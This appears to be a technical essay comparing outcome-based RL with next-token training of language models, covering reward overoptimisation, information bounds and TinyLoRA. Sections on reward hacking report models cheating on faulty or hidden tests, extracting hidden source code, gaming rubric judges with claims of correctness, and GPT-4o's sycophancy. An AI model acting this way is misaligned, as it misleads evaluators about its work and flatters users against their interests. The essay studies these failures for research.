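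In the training text, a share p of the examples are long and give every running product up to the answer, while the rest are short and give only the answer. With d = 50 and p = 25%, transformers using greedy decoding were still at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, after 50,000 updates on 256 new examples each, or 12.8 million examples in total.

The models had learned the long method. When the researchers sampled from the models at random, a quarter of the answers were long and correct, and the rest were short guesses, half of them right. If p is the share of long answers, accuracy was (1 + p)/2, or 62.5%. The models had matched the mixture in their training text, as the next-token loss requires.

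Greedy decoding fails because of the second token. All long examples begin with the first input number, which is the first running product. Short examples begin with the answer, which happens to equal the first input number half the time. The most probable first token is thus the first input number, with probability p + (1 − p)/2. Of the examples that begin this way, the share that are long is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

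At p = 25%, this share is 40%, so the most probable next step is to stop. The model then gives the first input number as its answer and is right half the time. The share passes 50% when p exceeds one third, and the trained transformers switched from guessing to perfect accuracy at about the same point.

RL changes p, and its simplest form here is repeated SFT on filtered successes. All the long attempts pass the filter but only half of the short ones do, so the share of long attempts among those that pass is again 2p/(1 + p), and the odds of a long attempt double in every round. Starting from 25%, one round raises the share to 40%, which is above one third, so greedy decoding gives the right answer from then on. This takes 6 rounds if 1% of the examples are long, 9 if 0.1% are, and 19 if one in a million is, though each round then needs enough attempts to include some long ones.

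In the experiments, GRPO and two other RL methods raised greedy accuracy from 50% to 100% after training on a tiny fraction as many examples as the first stage used, while the answers grew from 1 token to 50. Long attempts were correct more often, although the reward didn't favour length. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is efficient unless long examples become exponentially rarer as d grows. The reward in that proof is stricter than in most RLVR because it checks the working as well as the answer.

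With only 11 or 12 input numbers, the model eventually learned the task from next-token training alone. Starting RL too early, before the model had learned the long method, could make the answers longer without making them correct. When the task was multiplying two 7-digit numbers and 10% of the examples were long, the model did not learn the method from next-token training in any of three runs, so RL had no learned method to reinforce.

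The pattern also appeared in a pre-trained model, Llama 3.2 3B, on school-level word problems. When only 5% of the SFT examples showed their working, accuracy levelled off below the level reached when all of them did. GRPO closed the gap quickly, even when it started after one pass through the SFT data. Accuracy then continued to rise, and the model's answers stopped resembling the SFT examples, possibly because it was drawing on its pre-training.

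The study assumes that the training text contains correct step-by-step solutions to the task, even if they are rare. That seems plausible for school mathematics but much less so for unsolved problems. Under that assumption, the study explains exactly how a model trained to imitate text can give the user a guess even though it is able to work out the answer.

### What human judges preferred

The best-known early evidence of this gap for users comes from Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. They started with models trained on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries and used them for RLHF. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. The RLHF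 models wrote longer summaries, which explained only part of their advantage.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, which extended the method to general requests. Many of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's paid service, and about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and compared answers. The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained only to predict the next token in general text. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

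InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3, a model a hundred times larger, doesn't isolate the effect of scoring whole answers. InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations written for this purpose, and SFT on those demonstrations was enough to beat GPT-3 before RL improved the model further. Part of the advantage therefore came from next-token training on better text. In both studies, RL also used information about quality that was in the comparisons between answers but not in the demonstrations. The judges were paid contractors, whose preferences may differ from those of the people who wrote the prompts.

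### Whether the right prompt is enough

A defender of next-token prediction can reply that GPT-3 only needed a better prompt. Any distribution over texts is a product of next-token probabilities, as Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge, so a perfect predictor could already produce the expert's answers as well as everyone else's. On this view, the user only has to write a prompt that an expert's answer would follow.

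In the parity experiment, the model already had the ability before RL made the good behaviour the default. If the user supplied the first two running products, the model would be past the point where short examples stop, and it should complete the working correctly. Given the 62.5% accuracy of a single sample, a majority vote over 101 sampled answers would also be correct more than 99% of the time.

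Rewording the request doesn't help on the path-star task, because the model's prediction of the first step is no better than chance. Prompts also can't pick out good answers unless the training text gave some sign of which answers were good. For example, asking for an expert's answer produces the kind of text that follows claims of expertise, some of which come from people who are wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the reply by giving GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples of the behaviour they wanted. Its answers became much better, but the contractors still preferred those of InstructGPT at the same size 71% of the time, down from 85% without the special prompt. A stronger base model might narrow the gap further, since it would make better use of the examples.

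People also have to find the prompt, usually by trying several and keeping the one whose answers they like. This is a way of learning from whole-task outcomes without changing the model's parameters. Choosing the best of 1,024 prompts supplies at most 10 bits of information about what the user wants, all from judging finished answers.

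## How closely an outcome reward matches what users want

No training method has direct access to what the user wants, although people often defend outcome rewards by saying that they score this, whereas next-token prediction scores likeness to text. For an outcome reward, someone first writes down what counts as success, and then a program, a person or another model turns that into a number. The model learns only from this score, which is distinct from both the written criterion and what the user wants.

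Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to add discount codes. She wants the feature to work and the next programmer to be able to change it without breaking anything. In a training task based on this request, the criterion might be that one valid code per order takes 10% off the price. An agent that copies the price calculation into three files can still meet this criterion, although the copies will cause trouble later. The reward comes from four tests, none of which enters two codes on the same order, so a program that breaks the one-code limit by taking off another 10% for every code passes all four and gets a reward of 1.

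More tests could catch the double discount, because the criterion forbids it. They wouldn't catch the copied calculation unless someone first changed the criterion.

### Code that passes its tests

Both kinds of loss appear when people review code that has passed its tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that is built from real bug reports and scores patches by running tests. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had already merged, and they weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

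Some patches were rejected for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, which the benchmark's criterion doesn't cover. Others broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, which better tests could have caught. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

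The gap may be wider for larger changes. The human patches in that sample changed about 17 lines on average. In an earlier study, where the human patches averaged over 500 lines, METR (2025) reviewed 15 agent patches and found that none were ready to merge. METR estimated that even the patches that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of repair.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers only the loss between criterion and score. Each of its 30 programming tasks has a specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which tests each feature separately, but not the second, which tests the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group some rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

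The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden results, which is larger than the gap in nine out of ten runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but it probably includes many ordinary bugs. A program whose features work separately but fail together may simply have a bug. More capable models also had smaller gaps, which would be expected if bugs were the main cause. Either way, the visible score overstates how well the program meets its specification, especially for large programs that nobody has time to read.

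### Training harder on an imperfect score

A small error in a score can become a large one during training, because training favours any answer that scores well, even by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. Then they trained a language model to raise a proxy's score and tracked the gold model's score as well.

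They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by KL divergence. This is the average of log(p_new/p_start) over the trained model's answers, where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to an answer. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in RL followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with constants α and β fitted to the experiment. The proxy score kept rising as d increased, but the gold score rose and then fell. According to the formula, the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. At about 2.7 times that distance, the gold score is back where it started.

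The gold score also rose and then fell without RL, in best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed the formula d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with 60,000.

Larger reward models gave better gold scores, and so did more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the usual penalty for drifting from that model. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

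Random errors in the proxy don't easily explain why the gold score fell. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. An answer with a high proxy score then owes part of it to luck, and the expected gold score rises by only this fraction of the rise in the proxy score:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. It more likely falls because training moves the language model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores are unreliable.

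In this experiment, the gold model is the criterion and the proxy provides the score. The experiment doesn't include what users want, so the curves don't measure any gap between that and the criterion. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, whereas human judges disagree with each other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula for RL also fitted these methods, and correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline.

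Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can safely train on a given number of comparisons. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the gain in gold score can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold scores, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches about log(pM), moving the model further can't add much and risks overoptimisation. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by 38%. The predicted dependence on M matched the results well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments used best-of-n sampling and a direct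 reweighting of answers, so they are less informative about RL.

### Approval and benefit

A more accurate reward model would have helped in Gao's experiment, but better predictions of users' reactions would not have solved a problem OpenAI had in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions.

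The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other changes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so it is hard to know how much the clicks contributed.

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly went well, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. The user trial couldn't replace one because, like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers, so a flaw that users enjoy would raise both scores.

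OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may click thumbs-up on an encouraging answer and regret following it a year later. A reward model that predicted the click perfectly would still give that answer a high reward.

### Reward hacking in capable models

Replacing human approval with a program removes the incentive to flatter, but a program can also reward the wrong thing. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models exploit faulty tests. They altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the specification, for example by requiring a prime-checking function to reject 7, and told the models to follow the specification. Since a correct program always fails the altered tests, the pass rate measures how often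 models cheat.

On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test had a wrong expected value and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming problems with one wrong expected value, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report faulty tests. The SWE-bench rates of 76% and 54% were already measured with strict instructions, but letting the model hand the task to a person cut the 54% rate to 9%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

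Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR counted attempts as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

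| Scoring of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An RL run whose checker misses such cheating would use the scoring in the bottom row.

These tests of finished models don't prove that RL caused the cheating. In *Coding or Cheating?*, a small study by Gui (2026), nearly every model tried to obtain answers instead of deriving them, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui argues that the models learned this in flawed RL environments.

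Filtered SFT shows how that could happen. It trains a model on its successful attempts, in the proportions in which the model produced them, and an attempt that tricks the tests counts as a success. Suppose 10% of attempts at an easy task solve the problem and 0.1% trick the tests. Tricks are then about 1% of the successes, and a model trained to imitate the successes will nearly always solve the problem. On a hard task, where 0.01% of attempts solve the problem and 0.1% trick the tests, tricks make up 91% of the successes. The reward is the same in both cases, but on the hard task the model learns mainly to cheat. Because a model uses the same parameters for all tasks, it may then start to cheat on tasks it could have solved.

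### Wishes without a cheap check

Better tests can reduce this kind of cheating because a programmer can find out whether the code works with enough effort. Some things users want are much harder to check.

Good taste is hard to capture in an outcome reward. A developer can ask people which of two poems they prefer, but their answers show only what those people like. A model trained on the average preference may work badly for a user who wants something unusual.

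Long-term usefulness takes time to observe. The best evidence that software is maintainable is that programmers can still change it easily a year later. A model developer could get evidence sooner by having other agents make 20 successive changes to each finished program. If each change took as much compute as the original task, the check would take 20 times as much compute as the rollout it scored. The agents might also have trouble with different things than human programmers would.

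Scientific merit can take centuries to establish. Copernicus published his theory that the earth orbits the sun in 1543. A reward for fitting the data of the time would not have favoured it, because Ptolemy's earth-centred model predicted the positions of the planets about as well. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody measured such a shift until 1838. Astronomers had accepted the theory long before then, based on other evidence and their own judgement, which would be hard to turn into a reward.

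### Rubrics and model judges

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, using a reference answer as a guide. In one version of their method, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

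$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If a rubric has one of each and an answer misses only the important one, the reward is 1.3/2.0, or 0.65.

Another version, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives a single overall rating, worked better. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when the judge rated answers without a rubric. When the model wrote the rubrics without seeing reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%, so part of the benefit came from information in those answers.

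However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the trained models may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Three stronger models then graded the answers against the same rubrics.

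The researchers periodically checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% later. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.

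A better judge applies the rubric more accurately, but it still doesn't account for qualities the rubric leaves out. After RL with the stronger judge, judges given the rubric preferred the model's new answers, but judges without it still preferred the answers from before RL. The new answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because the rubrics mostly reward including particular content, which encourages the model to make more claims. All the judges were models, so it's uncertain whether patients or doctors would also have preferred the earlier answers.

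*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. The biases can favour long answers, flattery, or answers that include claims about their own quality. *OPD Before RL* (2026) gives an example of the last bias, in which a judge could score answers highly because they included claims of being correct. Scores fell when new instructions made the judge ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each criterion. Late in one training run, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric no longer separated better answers from worse ones on those prompts.

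A judge that scores every answer 0.1 too high does no harm in GRPO, because GRPO only compares answers with each other. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore looks for cases where the training judge's scores rise during training while a stronger judge's scores fall. To make the rubric harder to exploit, it randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in the rubric before RL begins.

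### Whether a faulty score is still closer to the user's aim

Next-token prediction also uses an imperfect score, so defenders of outcome rewards can accept the points above and still argue that an imperfect outcome score is better.

Several results suggest that an imperfect outcome reward can still improve a model. In Gao's experiment, training on the proxy raised the gold scores of language models that had already been through SFT on human demonstrations, before those scores began to decline. The tests in SWE-bench also help identify acceptable patches, even though maintainers would reject about half of those that pass. When METR had maintainers review failing patches for 27 issues, they found an acceptable patch for only one issue. In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, RL with rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench and SFT on expert answers scored 20.4%, though a benchmark scored by rubrics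 favours models trained on them. InstructGPT's success with human judges also fits this argument.

But these comparisons depend on how much training the model has had. More next-token training makes the model better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes, but there is no checker for it to trick. With an outcome reward, further training can make the score a worse guide to what the user wants. So the defenders are probably right about moderate training on a score that is much easier to earn honestly than by cheating. Their case is weaker for very hard tasks, and for rewards such as thumbs-up clicks, where the easiest way to please the user may not be in the user's interest.

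A developer can't tell from the training score alone when it has stopped being a good guide. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end. Even after training for too long on a faulty score, the model did better on HealthBench than it had before RL.

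## Why little outcome information can change a model so much

A pass/fail reward carries at most about one bit per rollout, yet RL can change a model's scores within a few dozen training steps. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single number theory problem. After 20 steps, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36% to 64%. Each step used 1,024 attempts, so the rewards carried at most 20,480 bits in total. At Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, that is as much information as about 6,800 tokens of ordinary text contain, and pre-training on so little text would probably have no visible effect.

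Counting steps makes RL look faster than it is, because the model had to write all 20,480 attempts. The result is surprising only given how little information the rewards contain. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025) treats the success of RL after pre-training as still largely unexplained.

### Relevant and irrelevant bits

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, proposed an explanation on his blog in July 2026. He accepts Ord and Patel's bit counts, but points out that most of the bits in a text are unrelated to whether a task succeeds, while the single bit in a pass/fail reward indicates exactly that.

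The fact that most of the information in a written solution is irrelevant to the answer doesn't by itself give RL an advantage. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens at 3 bits each, and only 1% of those bits concern the answer. That still leaves 30 relevant bits, compared with at most one bit from a reward. Millidge's explanation works only if the other 2,970 bits interfere with learning from the 30 relevant ones.

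Millidge argues that noise in each pre-training update keeps the model from making fine adjustments. Developers usually reduce the size of the updates late in pre-training, and the loss then drops quickly, within hundreds or thousands of steps. He attributes the drop to the smaller updates, which let the model make those adjustments. RL has a similar effect, except that all of the improvement goes into one kind of task.

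The explanation also holds only if the model can already nearly do the task. A few bits of well-targeted information can adjust a model that can already use English and do algebra, but they can't teach it either skill. Millidge uses this to explain why RL is so slow when it starts from scratch, as it did on Atari games, and why developers include examples of agentic work in mid-training before RL.

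Millidge calls all this speculative. He also assumes that the reward measures success correctly. His main evidence is that repeated SFT on a model's own successes works less well than RL, even though SFT corrects every token.

### Training 13 parameters

If RL provides only a few relevant bits, a very small change to the model should be enough to store them. Morris and colleagues tested this with a method called TinyLoRA.

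Most of a model's parameters are in large matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves such a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, which are the only part that training adjusts. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest possible LoRA still has about 3 million. TinyLoRA goes much lower:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. In the main experiments, TinyLoRA kept the top two directions, so each P_i is a fixed 2 × 2 matrix of random numbers. Training adjusts only the multipliers v_i. Many matrices can share multipliers, so the developer can train the whole model by adjusting a single number.

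Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Thirteen trained parameters take up 26 bytes.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Morris and colleagues explain this much as Millidge does. When a model makes many attempts at a problem, the features that help correlate with high rewards, while the others average out. A demonstration doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so a model trained with SFT has to store them all.

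But the comparison changes the source of the training text as well as the training method. RL used text that the model had written itself, while SFT used solutions from the dataset. A model trained to imitate someone else's solutions also has to learn their style, which may suit it less well than its own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if SFT used the model's own outputs.

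The starting score is also unclear. The paper's text lists 76% for the untrained model, but a table lists 88.2% for it and 76.0% for the smaller 3B version. The table's untrained scores come from another study, so the gap could be due to a difference in testing, or the 76% in the text could be the smaller model's score. RL beat SFT by 8 points with 13 parameters either way, but the explanation for SFT's lower score depends on where the model started. If it started at 76%, SFT improved it by 7 points and may have run out of capacity. If it started at 88.2%, SFT made it about 5 points worse. In that case, 13 parameters were enough for SFT to have a large effect, and the problem was what SFT taught the model rather than a lack of capacity.

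Results on harder problems give better evidence that small updates are enough for RL. After RL on harder mathematics, the 7B model's average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Morris and colleagues don't report SFT scores for this test, so we can't tell from it whether SFT needs more trained parameters.

Thirteen numbers are too few to contain a method for solving word problems, but they can make the model use one it already has. Morris and colleagues suggest that RL mostly changed the model's style, for example by making its answers longer. Consistent with this, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score. Qwen models also needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems during pre-training.

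### How much capacity RL uses

Thinking Machines ran its main RL tests on Llama-3.1-8B, because Qwen's pre-training had included data that improves performance at mathematics. The tests compared training the whole model with training a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest kind, which adds about 3 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model's size. On two sets of mathematics problems, the rank-1 LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full training. In a larger test with a Qwen model, the learning curves for different ranks and for full training were almost identical, and the models' reasoning grew longer in the same way.

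In SFT, by contrast, small LoRAs kept up with full training only for a while. The lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind.

The bit counts predict this difference. In one of the RL tests, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits of reward. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so 3 million parameters can store about 6 million bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire RL run used 5.3 million attempts, which give at most 5.3 million bits and would just fit.

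Thinking Machines also derives the limit of about one bit per attempt from the policy gradient itself. The update from one attempt is

$$G = A \cdot \text{grad} \log p(y \mid x)$$

where A is the advantage. Since the model wrote the text itself, only A can carry new information about what the checker will accept. Writing I for the information that the update provides about the checker, and H(A) for the average surprisal of the advantage,

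$$I(G;\ \text{checker} \mid \text{earlier training}) \le H(A)$$

If A has two possible values, this is at most 1 bit, however many parameters the update changes. The limit applies to policy gradients but not to methods that also learn from tool output.

The experiments and the derivation support Millidge's premise that RL adds very little information, but they don't test his claim that the extra bits in SFT are a hindrance.

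### RL on one problem

Wang and colleagues' experiments make it possible to separate new information from other effects of training. In the problem they studied most, the task is to find the wind speed at which a sail experiences a certain pressure. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, but the dataset's answer is 12.8. Before training, the model usually got every step before the final root right. It answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%.

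Wang and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on this problem alone, using 12.8 as the correct answer. Its accuracy on MATH500 reached about 74%, roughly the same as after RL on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one. RL on another single problem, this one in geometry, raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. RL on the full set brought it to 35.9%.

Every reward in the sail run depended on whether an attempt matched the same answer. However many rewards there were, they couldn't contain more information about the correct answer than the answer itself, which is about 4 bits for a model that gave that answer a probability of 6%. The rewards may also have taught the model how to format an answer, which would add a few more bits. A gain of nearly 40 points therefore can't consist mainly of new mathematical knowledge.

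Changing the answer, or removing the reward altogether, shows how much of the gain depended on the outcome.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| RL, answer 12.8 | 74.8% |
| RL, answer 12.7 | 73.4% |
| RL, answer 4 (wrong) | 57.0% |
| RL, answer 929725 (wrong) | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a term that encourages varied output | 63.4% |

The model almost never answered 929725, so nearly all its advantages were zero and it learned almost nothing from the reward. It still gained 28 points. Most of this gain came from the entropy term, a standard part of the training software that makes the model spread its probability over more tokens. Training with this term alone gave almost the same result.

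Much of the gain probably came from formatting. The untrained model sometimes repeated a meaningless phrase until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement on many problems to fixing such failures, and report the same for RL on the full set.

That leaves about 11 points that depended on the correct reward. This figure is approximate because the table gives the best MATH500 score from any point in each run. Training with the policy gradient alone reached 71.8%, so the reward could produce most of the improvement without the entropy term. Rewarding the answer 4, which was wrong, gave a lower score than using no reward, so the model learns from the outcome even when the outcome is wrong.

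Training on one problem required far fewer labels but almost as much compute. The model was already solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but its average on the six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By the end of the run, after more than a million attempts, its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to other problems were still readable and mostly correct.

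The effect was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on one problem raised its average from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on the full set raised it to 19.8%. The large gains in few steps may therefore depend as much on Qwen's mathematics models as on RL.

### Guarantees from a short description

A small update is also less likely to have memorised its training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) turns this idea into a guarantee about accuracy on new problems.

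If C bits are enough to describe the change that training made to a model, there are at most 2^C such changes. When C is small compared with the number of training problems, it is unlikely that any of these changes scores much better on those problems than on new ones of the same kind. With m training problems and n attempts at each, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \ge \text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

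Even a rank-1 LoRA is far too large for this. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) allows only a few kilobytes for about 500,000 problems and a loss of 10 percentage points. That is less than 1/500 the size of the smallest standard LoRA for a model with 4 billion parameters.

Zhu and colleagues therefore compressed the result of RL in stages. They first trained a teacher with RL, using an ordinary LoRA. Then they used on-policy distillation to train a student that had only 16 TinyLoRA multipliers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total. Finally, they rounded every multiplier to one of five values.

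The change then took from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for writing database queries. At 3 bits per token, that is the information in about 1,100 to 2,700 tokens of text. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

For mathematics, C was 7,726 bits, m was 456,285 and n was 64. With δ = 5%, the formula gives a loss of 8.6 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 training problems, which adds 2.2 points of uncertainty. The guaranteed accuracy on new problems is therefore about 11 points below the measured accuracy. Across the four subjects they tested, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's accuracy but 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's.

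The largest gain was on database queries, but some of it may come from learning to put the final query inside a particular tag, which the task also required. The guarantee depends only on how briefly one can describe what the model learned, not on its content.

These results support the view that RL makes a small and general change, but they are less favourable to the view that small updates work only with outcome rewards, because the students learned from the teacher's scores on every token. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same few parameters directly with RL, the guarantees were about 15% lower on average. Scoring every token therefore worked better than scoring the outcome when the model wrote the text itself, even with so few trainable parameters. The teacher had already learned from outcomes, and its scores would differ from the student's predictions mainly where RL had changed the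 teacher. These results suggest that SFT did badly in Morris and colleagues' test because of the text it used, not because it scored each token.

### A test on the model's own successes

SFT on filtered successes trains on every token of text that the model itself wrote. On average, it moves the model in the same direction as the policy gradient. If irrelevant tokens are what limit SFT, it should matter whether they still have an effect in this case.

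Suppose a model begins 30% of its solutions with "First", and that this has no effect on whether they succeed. About 30% of its successes will then begin with "First". SFT on these successes raises the score of "First" by 0.7 for each solution that begins with it and lowers the score by 0.3 for each one that doesn't. The average change is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

If the model begins 30% of its solutions with "First" and another writer begins 80% that way, the average change is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.5. Using more solutions doesn't reduce it. Training pushes the model towards the writer's habit until it also begins 80% of its solutions with "First". This push is consistent and unrelated to the task, although Millidge calls such effects noise.

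In SFT on the model's own successes, irrelevant tokens do add noise in the ordinary sense, because a small sample may contain too many solutions that begin with "First". But RL has the same problem, since it also multiplies every token of an attempt by the same number. The difference is in the multiplier. Filtered SFT uses R, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. RL with a baseline uses R − P, where P is the pass rate. For a token that has no effect on success, the variance of the noise is proportional to the average square of the multiplier:

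$$\frac{\text{noise in filtered SFT}}{\text{noise in RL}} = \frac{P}{P(1-P)} = \frac{1}{1-P}$$

The useful part of the average update is the same for filtered SFT and RL. Filtered SFT has only 1.1 times as much noise variance as RL at a pass rate of 10%, but twice as much at 50% and ten times as much at 90%, where it would need ten times as many attempts for an equally precise update. Millidge is therefore partly right that RL has less noise, but this advantage comes from the baseline and is large only on tasks the model already does well.

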